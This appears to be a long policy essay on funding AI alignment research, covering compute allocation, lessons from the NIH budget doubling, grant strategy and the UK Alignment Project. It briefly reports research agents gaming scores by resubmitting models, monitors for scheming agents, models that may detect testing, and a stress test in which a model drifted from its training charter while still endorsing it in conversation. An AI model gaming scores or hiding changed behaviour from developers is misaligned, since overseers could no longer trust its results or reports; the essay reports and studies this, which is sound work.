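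Researchers can reduce this risk by giving agents tasks that a program can score and blocking their access to the test questions, as Chen and colleagues did. They still caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by submitting the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating affected a reported result. But the final review of suspicious cases relied on Opus 4.8, which had also done the research, and the agents were not trying hard to hide what they did.

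AI reviewers can save experts some time. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found, but listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints. Because both papers they reviewed were bad, the study could not show whether they recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

### Access to computing power

AI agents that think of experiments faster need more chips to run them. Forethought, a research organisation, has asked whether AI systems that could fully automate AI development would go on to create far more advanced systems within months. It names a fixed stock of computing power as one of two major obstacles, because the stock limits how many experiments can run at once. But it thinks more efficient algorithms could partly get round this limit.

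Funders outside the AI companies can rent chips and pay to use released models, but small experiments cost little. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Even if the cost of chips tripled that total, $100 million would pay for around 35,000 such runs. Someone would have to find 35,000 worthwhile problems, each with a reliable way to score the answers.

Experiments on the largest models can absorb far more funding, but money alone may not secure access. Anthropic cooperated with Chen's trial on an early version of Opus 4.8, and an outside nonprofit would have needed the company's permission to do the same. The amount of safety research on the newest models therefore depends largely on how companies divide their own computing power. By its own count, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share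 was about 12 per cent in research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety work often needs fewer chips than training a large model, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean little effort.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to align systems far more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

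The pledge had no published schedule and no outside body to check it. Even if OpenAI had kept it, the pledged share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the company acquired more, because the pledge covered only what it had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the original amount would be 2 per cent of the new total.

### Gan's model of a laboratory's computing power

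In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company that gives safety research more computing power should take it from customers or from capability research. He models a single laboratory over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The laboratory starts by giving 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

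The danger in any month, h, is the chance that people lose control of AI if they haven't already. In simplified notation,

h = (a + b × v) × e^(−Z)

Here a is the danger of operating a system at its present level for a month, v is the speed at which capability rises, b is the danger that each further step brings, and Z is safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level, but it also means more months exposed to the danger of the present level.

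A regulator in the model minimises the total danger, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any advance is delayed. In the main case, customers lose 11.5 per cent of their service over the 18 months. If they give up a constant share, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent. Diverting more to safety early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. It reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. Also taking some chips from capability research would lower either probability by less than one further percentage point.

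Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the chips once that research is finished. If customers can use them, delaying the research harms customers a lot, so it is better to take computing power from customers now. If customers can't, delay does little harm and capability research should contribute too. In the main case, customers are the better source if they would have more than 63.5 per cent of computing power afterwards. But a laboratory that starts with more than about 64 per cent in capability research should take from that research first, even if customers could use every chip. Gan thinks Anthropic may be such a laboratory, because its accounts suggest that at least 73 per cent of its computing costs go to something other than serving paying customers.

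The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose many of the other values himself, so these percentages are not forecasts. He also assumes diminishing returns to safety computing power, with half of safety learning needing no dedicated chips and the other half growing with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Tripling that share, roughly as in the main case, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent, an elasticity of around 0.3.

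The model also leaves out researchers. A company could follow it exactly and triple its alignment team's chips, but have nobody with time to design the experiments. The model is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety computing power than for predicting how much research that computing power would produce.

### Do expensive experiments address the main problem?

Some people who worry about AI would give very little extra money to experiments of any size. They fear a "sharp left turn", a rapid jump in an AI system's abilities after which the methods that controlled weaker systems stop working. Experiments on today's models can't reproduce such a jump. On this view, the field needs a new idea about how to align a far more capable system, and someone may have to think for a thousand hours to find it. Companies also already run many experiments, so a donor's money may pay for work that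 would have happened anyway.

A related complaint is that researchers can spend $50,000 on a single experiment with less scrutiny than a nonprofit would give to hiring a person. That is a reason to ask what each experiment could change, but not to avoid experiments. A project worth a year of a researcher's time is usually also worth $10,000 of computing power, which is a small fraction of what the researcher costs.

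The evidence so far cannot settle the larger objection. The methods in Chen's study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, whereas the best method from April made no clear difference to a commercial model. Neither result is much evidence about a system far beyond human ability. But if the objection is right, very little of the research that matters most can be automated. If agents could take over only a tenth of the thinking in that research, unlimited computing power would make it about 11 per cent faster.

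## What happened when other research budgets rose quickly

Most alignment research still needs people, and other fields offer some evidence of how quickly a research workforce can grow. The best-studied case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Its annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then almost stopped growing. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) used this episode to warn against a similar surge in other sciences.

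A coalition in Congress had wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. *The writing on the wall* reports that the budget grew by an average of about 9 per cent a year between 1970 and 1998, and by almost 15 per cent a year during the doubling. Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, the budget was 66 per cent larger in 2003 than in 1998. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, biomedical scientists did not foresee the size or speed of the increase, so they had little chance to prepare.

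### What universities did with the money

American universities started building, and their research space grew by 30 per cent between 2001 and 2011, mostly for biology and medicine, according to Stephan's *The Endless Frontier* (2013), quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Vannevar Bush* (2013). They paid for the expansion partly with debt, according to The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), and hired many researchers on "soft money", meaning that their salaries depended on winning grants. A university that did both would need more grants every year, long after 2003.

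NIH grants grew more in size than in number. The number of R01s awarded each year, NIH's main grants for scientists who run their own laboratories, rose by about 18 per cent between 1998 and 2003. The average new grant in 2003 was 59 per cent larger than in 1997, before adjusting for inflation.

Laboratories wanted extra staff straight away, but a doctorate takes years, so they hired postdocs, researchers who have finished a doctorate and work under a senior scientist. Much of the increase came from scientists born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. The number of principal investigators, who lead the laboratories, barely changed. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group could expect a post in academic research. The fellows now entering alignment research could face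 a similar shortage of posts.

The extra money did not make grants easier to win, because applications rose at least as fast as awards.

| R01 and equivalent grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous grant holders | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
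| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Young scientists gained little from the doubling of the NIH budget. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The doubling did not cause this rise, but NIH didn't use the new money to reverse it.

### When the growth stopped

NIH's budget grew by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, then not at all for two years. By 2007 it could buy 10.9 per cent less biomedical research than at its peak, and NIH's own laboratories had lost 9 per cent of their principal investigators.

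Scientists responded by applying more often. In 2006 they submitted 43 per cent more R01 applications than in 1998, while NIH made 4 per cent fewer awards. Many submitted several proposals because they feared having to close their laboratories. About half of the new proposals funded in 2003 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with only 28 per cent of those funded in 2007. Writing and reviewing proposals took time away from research, and Freeman and Van Reenen suspected that it also pushed scientists towards safer topics.

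The imbalance between applicants and grants lasted. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that about 60,000 scientists applied for research project grants in the five years to 2003 and almost 90,000 in the five years to 2015, but only about 27,500 won one in each period. Jaffe strongly supports higher spending on science, but he concluded in *Double research funding?* that the surge had hurt American life scientists.

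Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crash with a model that economists normally use for investment in machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent of them leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 researchers in five years, it has to grow by 100 a year, and by the fifth year it takes in 170 newcomers. Once it reaches 1,500 and stops growing, it needs only 75 a year. More than half the openings for newcomers disappear within a year, even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field took ten years to reach 1,500, its intake would peak at about 120 and then fall by less than 40 per cent.

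Hiring ten people at once also disrupts a laboratory more than hiring two a year. If disruption rises with the square of the number added each year, adding 100 people a year for five years causes twice as much disruption in total as adding 50 a year for ten. But over the first ten years, the slower field does 1,250 fewer researcher-years of work, so slow growth is worthwhile only if that work can wait.

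The Finch and Pea's *All Trace of the Doubled NIH Budget Has Vanished* (2013) compares the doubling of the NIH budget with steady growth of 3.3 per cent a year after inflation, the average from 1971 to 1998. At that rate, the budget in 2015 would have bought about 74 per cent more than in 1998. The actual budget lost 22 per cent of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015, so in 2015 it bought only about 30 per cent more than in 1998. By a rough calculation, total spending from 1998 to 2015 was much the same on both paths. The doubling may therefore have brought scientists little extra money while causing much disruption. We can't be sure, because Congress might not have kept up the steady growth.

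### What the research produced

Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to show that the doubling had raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year grew steadily after 1999, with no clear jump, and the share of the country's scientific articles that were in biology and medicine did not rise. But counting papers ignores their quality, and Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged that nobody knows how many would have been published without the doubling.

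The best evidence that NIH money was productive comes from *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019), which examines whether extra funding for an area of research leads companies to patent more. Simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas could mislead, because promising areas may attract both more public money and more companies.

To separate the effect of funding from an area's promise, Azoulay and colleagues used a quirk of NIH's rules. Committees rank applications within a scientific subject, such as cell signalling. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds the applications on its own disease in order of rank until its money runs out. Near the cut-off, luck largely determines which applications succeed. If an area has six applications there, about three should win. If four win, the area has received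 a windfall that has little to do with its promise. The researchers used these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding, with data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included related patents that did not cite NIH research, so it should not have risen if public money had just replaced companies' own spending. More than half of the additional patents were mainly about diseases other than the one the money was meant for. By one rough calculation, each dollar of NIH funding led to $2.34 in drug sales.

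The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler comparison that did not rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6. The corresponding elasticities of patents with respect to funding are 0.44 and 0.59. Both are below one, so returns diminish. These elasticities describe ordinary differences in funding between areas, so we can't infer from them what a tenfold increase would do.

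These results are compatible with Freeman and Van Reenen's. The windfalls went to scientists who had already written good proposals and could start work soon, so the results show what money achieves when capable people are ready to use it. A sudden increase for a whole field also has to fund new laboratories and untested staff. NIH could therefore have used another $10 million well in most areas while spending much of an extra $10 billion badly.

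Trainees may also have done better than the shortage of professorships suggests. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed people who began postdoctoral training between 1992 and 1994, and found that more of them ended up in industry than in tenured research posts. Companies could employ many alignment trainees too, but some of those trainees would make AI systems more capable instead of safer.

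### The National Cancer Act and the Manhattan Project

When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, cancer researchers had less to build on than biomedical scientists did in 1998, when methods were well developed. The Science Coalition says the Act substantially increased funding for the National Cancer Institute, whose budget roughly tripled between 1971 and 1975. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence.

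Scientists did not yet understand what makes a cell cancerous. A large programme looked for viruses that cause human cancer, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of cases. In 1976 researchers showed that normal cells carry a close relative of a gene that lets a virus cause tumours in chickens. Research over the following years showed that changes in a cell's own genes drive most cancers. As Azoulay and colleagues note, Novartis used decades of publicly funded research on mutations and cell signalling to develop the leukaemia drug Gleevec. American regulators approved it in 2001, 30 years after the Act. The early money probably helped by paying for basic research, but no budget could have produced such a drug by 1976.

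The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, absorbed money much faster. It began in 1942, tested a bomb in July 1945 and had cost about $2 billion by the end of that year. At its peak it employed roughly 125,000 people, but most of them built or ran factories. About 90% of the money went on these factories and on producing uranium and plutonium. Research can absorb a lot of money quickly when it needs expensive equipment, as some alignment experiments do.

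The Manhattan Project recruited its leading scientists from universities, where the war had stopped much ordinary research, so it did not have to train them. Many were refugees from Europe. They had a good theory to start from, since nuclear fission had been discovered in 1938 and physicists had worked out much of how a bomb might function before the project began. Managers could also move people quickly. When tests in 1944 showed that plutonium would not work in the simplest bomb design, Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around another design within weeks.

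### How alignment research compares

| Condition | Manhattan Project | National Cancer Act | NIH doubling | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined goal | A working bomb | Cures for many different diseases | More medical research | Clear for some known failures |
| Existing theory | Strong | Weak on the causes of cancer | Strong in some subjects | Weak for very capable systems |
| Command over people | Strong | Little | Little | Mostly inside AI companies |
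| Motivation | Fear of a German bomb | Public demand for a cure | Ordinary scientific careers | Strong for many, with better-paid alternatives |

Some alignment research has a goal as clear as the Manhattan Project's, such as reducing the kinds of misbehaviour that Chen and colleagues measured with a program. Aligning systems far beyond human ability is more like cancer research in 1971. Researchers have useful methods for today's models but no agreed explanation of what would keep a much more capable system safe. A large budget with a short deadline could therefore lead to many experiments on the wrong mechanism.

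Donors can't order anyone to work on alignment, but an AI company could reassign its own researchers within days if its directors thought the danger serious enough. It would probably lose some of them to competitors, which Oppenheimer had less reason to worry about. Many alignment researchers fear a catastrophe, as the wartime physicists did, but governments and companies disagree about how likely one is, and few other scientists have set aside their own work to help.

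### Fast growth and steady growth

Funding for AI safety is growing much faster than NIH's budget did. The field is small enough to grow quickly by recruiting from neighbouring fields. But if Coefficient Giving stopped expanding its funding, many of the recruits could lose their career prospects at once, and governments' AI safety budgets are too small to make up the shortfall.

An earlier American boom suggests that a sudden stop can do more harm than fast growth. According to Stephan, federal spending on university research rose fivefold between 1958 and 1968, and newly qualified scientists had good job prospects. Spending then grew by only 5 per cent over the next ten years, after inflation. The number of physics doctorates fell by 60 per cent, although the end of draft deferments for graduate students also contributed.

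Freeman and Van Reenen recommend choosing a sustainable level of research and growing steadily towards it. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), they accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better, and a short deadline would be a good reason for one. They also suggest adding money to each grant for a reserve that could support researchers when growth stops. For example, a nonprofit that spends $10 million a year could put aside an extra $1 million each year. After five years, the reserve could cover half its budget for a year while it looked for other funders or reduced its staff gradually.

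We can't learn from a few famous cases how much each condition matters. The Manhattan Project had all four at once, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded without, for example, its command over people. We also remember it because it worked, while crash programmes that failed get less attention. None of the famous programmes could rent research labour by the hour, as alignment funders now can, so a surge in alignment funding might leave fewer trainees stranded when it ends.

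## Which work to fund, and who should pay for it

Once a funder has decided how fast to grow, she still has to divide each year's money between research grants, training and other uses. As with the choice between research and training, she should move money between uses until the last dollar in each adds the same amount.

### Dividing $100 million

Suppose that x million dollars of research grants produce 3√x units of progress and x million dollars of training produce 4√x. The marginal returns are 3/(2√x) and 4/(2√x). A funder with $100 million does best by spending $36 million on research, which produces 18 units, and $64 million on training, which produces 32. The total is 50 units, and another million dollars spent on either would add about 0.25 units.

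The table compares this split with others. The last column is for a different case, in which every project needs $600,000 for research and $400,000 to train its supervisor, and neither is useful without the other.

| Research | Training | Progress if each use works alone | Projects if each needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0 | 30 | 0 |
| $80m | $20m | 44.7 | 50 |
| $60m | $40m | 48.5 | 100 |
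| $50m | $50m | 49.5 | 83 |
| $36m | $64m | 50 | 60 |
| $20m | $80m | 49.2 | 33 |
| $0 | $100m | 40 | 0 |

When research and training each produce progress independently, avoiding an extreme split matters more than finding the exact best one. An equal split loses only 1 per cent of the possible progress. A funder who mixed up the two formulas would spend $64 million on research and $36 million on training, and would get 48 of a possible 50 units. If she put everything into research, she would lose 40 per cent. But an uneven split is only a small mistake if both uses are worth something. If training achieved nothing, an equal split would produce 21 units instead of the 30 available from research alone.

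A wrong split loses many more projects when projects need both inputs. An equal split then loses a sixth of the projects, and the split that was best in the first case loses 40 per cent. A funder who suspects that projects in her field need both inputs should find out which one is short before she spends much.

The rule applies to the whole field's spending, so a single donor's grants can reasonably look lopsided. If others had already paid for supervisors for 200 projects, our funder should put her whole $100 million into research, which would pay for 167 of those projects. A donor with $50,000 can't noticeably change the marginal return on anything, so she should normally give it all to whichever use has the highest return now.

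### What each use relieves, and how soon

The delays in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence about each bottleneck.

| Use | Bottleneck it relieves | Delay before it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Good teams without money | Months | Senior researchers |
| Training and mentors | Too few senior researchers | Several years, or under a year for research managers | Supervisors' time |
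| Grantmakers | Proposals and ideas waiting for attention | Up to a year | Few suitable candidates |
| Operations staff and founders | Researchers without an organisation to employ them | One or two years | Few experienced people |
| Computing power and AI labour | Slow or small experiments | Weeks, for released models | Expert checking and access to new models |
| Prizes | Funders' ignorance of who can solve a problem | One to four years | Problems with a reliable test |
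| Policy advocacy | Developers' weak reasons to use safety research | Unpredictable | Few organisations, and opponents |

The uses of money with the highest marginal return may be too small to absorb much of it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to place tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money is held up because there are only a tiny number of advisers. The post is a job advertisement, but even if it is right, fifty more grantmakers at an illustrative $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A large funder should fund these jobs first if it can find the people, but nearly all its money will still have to go elsewhere.

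A grantmaker who offers a prize needs less judgement at the start, because she pays whoever succeeds and doesn't have to guess who that will be. A four-year, $100 million prize for removing carbon dioxide from the air drew 1,300 teams from 88 countries. Companies that took part raised $3.3 billion from investors during the contest, though some would have raised money without it. In alignment, a funder could offer a prize for the probe that finds the most backdoors in a hidden collection of models. She would have trouble writing rules for a prize for a theory of how to align systems far beyond human ability, because the judges might disagree about whether anyone had won. Prizes also favour teams that can pay their own staff until the winner is announced.

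### Research or advocacy

Some people in effective altruism think donors should spend the next dollar on policy advocacy, because technical research now has plenty of money while groups campaigning for regulation of extreme risks, or for an international treaty, have little. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 covers technical safety, security and field-building, which supports the claim about technical research. Advocacy's small budget could mean that donors have overlooked a good opportunity or that few organisations could use more money, so it doesn't show that advocacy has the higher marginal return.

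In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht warns that American policy groups are not ready for the money that AI company employees may soon offer them. He counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, and thinks most follow the same narrow strategy. New donors could push these groups to expand beyond what they can do well, or could withhold their money. He expects concentrated, visible spending to provoke opponents, and says heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

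Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the bill, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht accepts that the groups had reasons for this, since they expected a better offer later and had allies who would never accept the exchange. But he worries that other politicians will now be afraid to propose a compromise.

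Leicht liked the draft and admits his bias. He also thinks the draft would probably have failed anyway, so the episode is weak evidence that the groups did harm. His point about the small number of organisations is stronger, and the problem resembles the shortage of founders in research. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups, including some that can talk to politicians the present coalition doesn't reach.

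Advocacy, unlike most mathematics grants, also has opponents who can respond. If donors spend $50 million on a campaign for regulation, AI companies may spend more on lobbying against it. Supporters reply that the companies would at least have to spend that money, and that the public distrusts them. Supporters also argue that a group with a plan ready could have great influence after a serious accident. That is a good reason to keep several competent groups going through quiet years, but it doesn't show how much larger they should be. Some of the new money also can't pay for election campaigns, because it is in donor-advised funds.

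### Would companies have paid anyway?

Displacement occurs when new money replaces money that someone else would have spent on the same work. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safer, since accidents damage their brands and can lead to lawsuits or regulation. A company that seeks only profit will spend on safety until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable.

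Suppose an AI company wants $100 million of work on monitoring its coding agents. If donors pay for $20 million of the same work and publish it, the company needs to spend only $80 million. Total spending on monitoring is still $100 million, and the donors have in effect given the company $20 million, which it may spend on capabilities. The total would rise only if donors paid for more than $100 million of the work.

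Displacement is usually partial, and a funder can allow for it with a simple formula:

net return = r × (1 − d)

A project's net return is r(1 − d), where r is the progress that a million dollars of the work produces and d is the share of the work that somebody else would have paid for. A monitoring project with an r of 10 and a d of 0.8 has a net return of 2. A theoretical project with an r of 4 and a d of 0.1 has a net return of 3.6, so the funder should choose it even though it produces less progress per dollar. These numbers are made up, and nobody has good estimates of d for alignment research.

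The argument holds only if outside work is a close substitute for the company's own, the company notices it and cuts its budget, and the company would otherwise have done the work as well and as soon. Each of these conditions can fail. A company may keep its monitoring methods secret, whereas a nonprofit can publish its own for every developer to use. Researchers who care about catastrophic risk may also do the work better than a team trying to avoid bad publicity. Outside findings can also make a company spend more, for instance by exposing a fault it has to repair. Public medical research seems to have had a similar effect, since Azoulay and colleagues found that it increased private patenting.

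Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated from public information that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five very large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. Teams this small must leave a lot of useful work undone, but that doesn't refute the argument. A company may have kept its team small because further safety work would not be profitable. Displacement is probably greater now than in 2024, since the attack on Hugging Face gave companies stronger commercial reasons to prevent accidents.

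Some people extend the argument to governments and the public. Accidents make people worry and demand more safety work, which prevents accidents until the worry fades. On this view, a donor who prevents small accidents today may also remove the pressure for rules that would prevent a large one later. This holds only if governments respond sensibly to accidents and the accidents stay small enough to learn from. Letting them happen also harms the people whose systems the agents break into. The argument is a fair reason for donors to prefer research on more advanced systems, but they would need a better one to withhold a safeguard that already works.

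### Work that companies leave undone

OpenAI's account of its grant to the Alignment Project suggests which work companies are unlikely to do themselves. According to Business Today, OpenAI thinks AI developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans and would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* calls for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". The company has an interest in presenting this division of labour as sensible, but its critics largely agree. Resolution's founders think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that urgent work on current models draws in even people who join to do something else.

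Companies pay for some outside research. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists 11 recipients of a little over $5 million in total. The grants followed calls for proposals on biological and cyber risks, agent testing and synthetic content. Most of these topics concern harms that could soon embarrass the Forum's members. But one grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect agents scheming against their users, which suggests that companies also have some interest in funding work on misalignment.

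AI companies have the least reason to pay for research that might show that their own methods fail or that they should delay a product. Resolution gives this as a reason for staying independent, since it expects to find obstacles as well as solutions and wants to be free to publicise them. Donors can pay for such work, but the new donors may own shares in those companies. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* discusses what happens when donations from an AI company's staff become the main income of organisations meant to oversee it. An auditor might soften a report on Anthropic if most of its budget came from people holding Anthropic shares. Governments and donors without such shares would avoid this problem, although a government that hopes for investment from AI companies has its own conflict of interest.

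One way to guard against displacement is to ask for research that would not take place without the grant. UK AISI's *Grants* sets this condition for the Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project. Applicants will say their research meets the condition, so a funder could learn more by asking alignment staff at two or three companies whether they expect to do the same work within a year.

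### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some alignment research helps developers build more powerful systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a standard alignment technique that also made chatbots far more useful as products. If faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, this research also does some harm, which the size of the grant doesn't reflect.

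Suppose a share ρ (rho) of a project's effect goes into capabilities and the rest into safety. If a unit of capability progress does c units of harm and a unit of safety progress does s units of good, the project helps only when

ρ < s / (s + c)

If faster capabilities do as much harm as the same amount of safety does good, ρ has to be below 50 per cent. If they do three times as much harm, it has to be below 25 per cent.

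Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a way to make AI companies pay for alignment research. An independent body would help the companies share data and computing power, charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from their faster progress, and spend the fees on the research. In his model, the scheme fails if too much of that research adds to capabilities, however much money is raised. Kapelko concludes that the main difficulty is choosing research that doesn't speed up the race, rather than finding the money for it.

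He derives his result from assumed equations and uses no data on real grants. He suggests estimating ρ from how closely scores on a safety test follow models' general ability. But a close relation may mean only that capable models do well on the test, which is weak evidence about whether a particular project made any model more capable.

A funder can still use the idea when comparing proposals. A better probe for planted backdoors probably does little for capabilities, whereas a method that keeps an agent on task for three days is worth a lot to a company. The company would probably have paid for that method itself, so a donor who funds it adds less harm and less good. Publication also matters, because a finding that helps every developer speeds up the race more than one that a single team keeps to itself. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default, but only after reviewing whether a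 result could be misused.

### What governments can do that donors can't

Governments can pay for university posts and doctoral places across a whole country for decades, while a donor can endow a professorship. At an illustrative £40,000 a year each, 800 doctoral students would cost £32 million a year. This would help with the slowest bottleneck, the supply of senior researchers, because some of these students could become senior researchers in the 2030s if universities have enough people to supervise them. Governments can also grant visas to researchers from abroad, which donors can't do even if they fund the salaries.

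Shared computing facilities are another advantage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Geodesic Research, acknowledges that it was "made possible only by" access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, arranged the access. The study also relied on the donor Coefficient Giving, which supports Geodesic, and on OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave Geodesic free use of their models. It needed both staff and computing power, and a larger salary budget would have helped little without the supercomputer.

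Governments can also offer steadier budgets than donors whose wealth depends on share prices, though they don't always do so, as the NIH doubling showed. AI policy has been especially changeable. The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, and Leicht describes American policy as erratic, with executive orders that officials announce and then delay, reverse or ignore.

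Pay is a more constant difficulty. Civil service pay scales can't match AI companies' offers, and normal recruitment takes months. The UK institute has partly got round this. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a special structure within government that lets the institute work like a start-up, and reports that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has found keeping them harder, as the departures for Resolution showed.

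Public money often comes with conditions that suit universities better than new organisations. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a report on agreed milestones, and UK AISI's *How to apply* sets similar terms for the Alignment Project. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit that spends £50,000 a month has to cover its first payroll from another source.

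### The UK Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the approximately $12 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Transformer's definition was narrow, since Coefficient Giving's own total of $168 million for 2024 includes security and field-building. Even so, this one public fund was large relative to other funding for alignment research.

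More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. The first deadline was 10 September, and applicants were due to hear a week later. If reviewers had waited for the deadline and spent 15 minutes on each application, the work would have taken five people the whole week. The reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full versions to experts for review. Decisions were due in November, about four months after the launch.

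By the time the institute announced its 60 grants in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. About a fifth came from OpenAI, and Microsoft had also joined. At the average grant of £450,000, the additional £12 million would pay for about 27 projects. If the late money allowed the fund to accept more of its shortlist, some good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. We don't know whether the other 41 shortlisted proposals were good enough to fund.

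Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. One pays five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Canada contributes through its research organisation CIFAR, with four Canadian projects each due to receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

Recipients can also get computing power, along with regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers that Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes as continuing mentorship. The advice matters because many recipients are new to the subject. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and how systems that deliberately forget things would behave. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya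 Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Grants like these can add experienced people to alignment without taking any from existing teams. An adviser who knows the field can tell these newcomers early if alignment researchers have already answered or abandoned a question.

However, only a few people can give this advice. If each project took two hours of a senior researcher's time a week, 60 projects would take 120 hours a week, which is full-time work for three people. Several of the fund's team are now at Resolution, so recipients may get less help than they expected.

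The fund has begun to produce results. It helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which tested a method that AI companies have promoted. In this method, a developer trains a model on many documents describing how it should behave before teaching it to answer users, in the hope that the documents will guide it in situations that later training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They trained one group of models on 190 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) about a charter of fair rules, and another group on text about maximising profit.

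All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time when tested on cases where the principles conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

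The method also only partly met its supporters' hopes when the later examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. In the largest model, reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may use better versions of the method than the published ones. Donors and governments should still expect to pay for studies like this one, because companies that rely on the method have little to gain from publishing its failures. The study comes from a fund with 60 projects, and most of the others are less than a year old.

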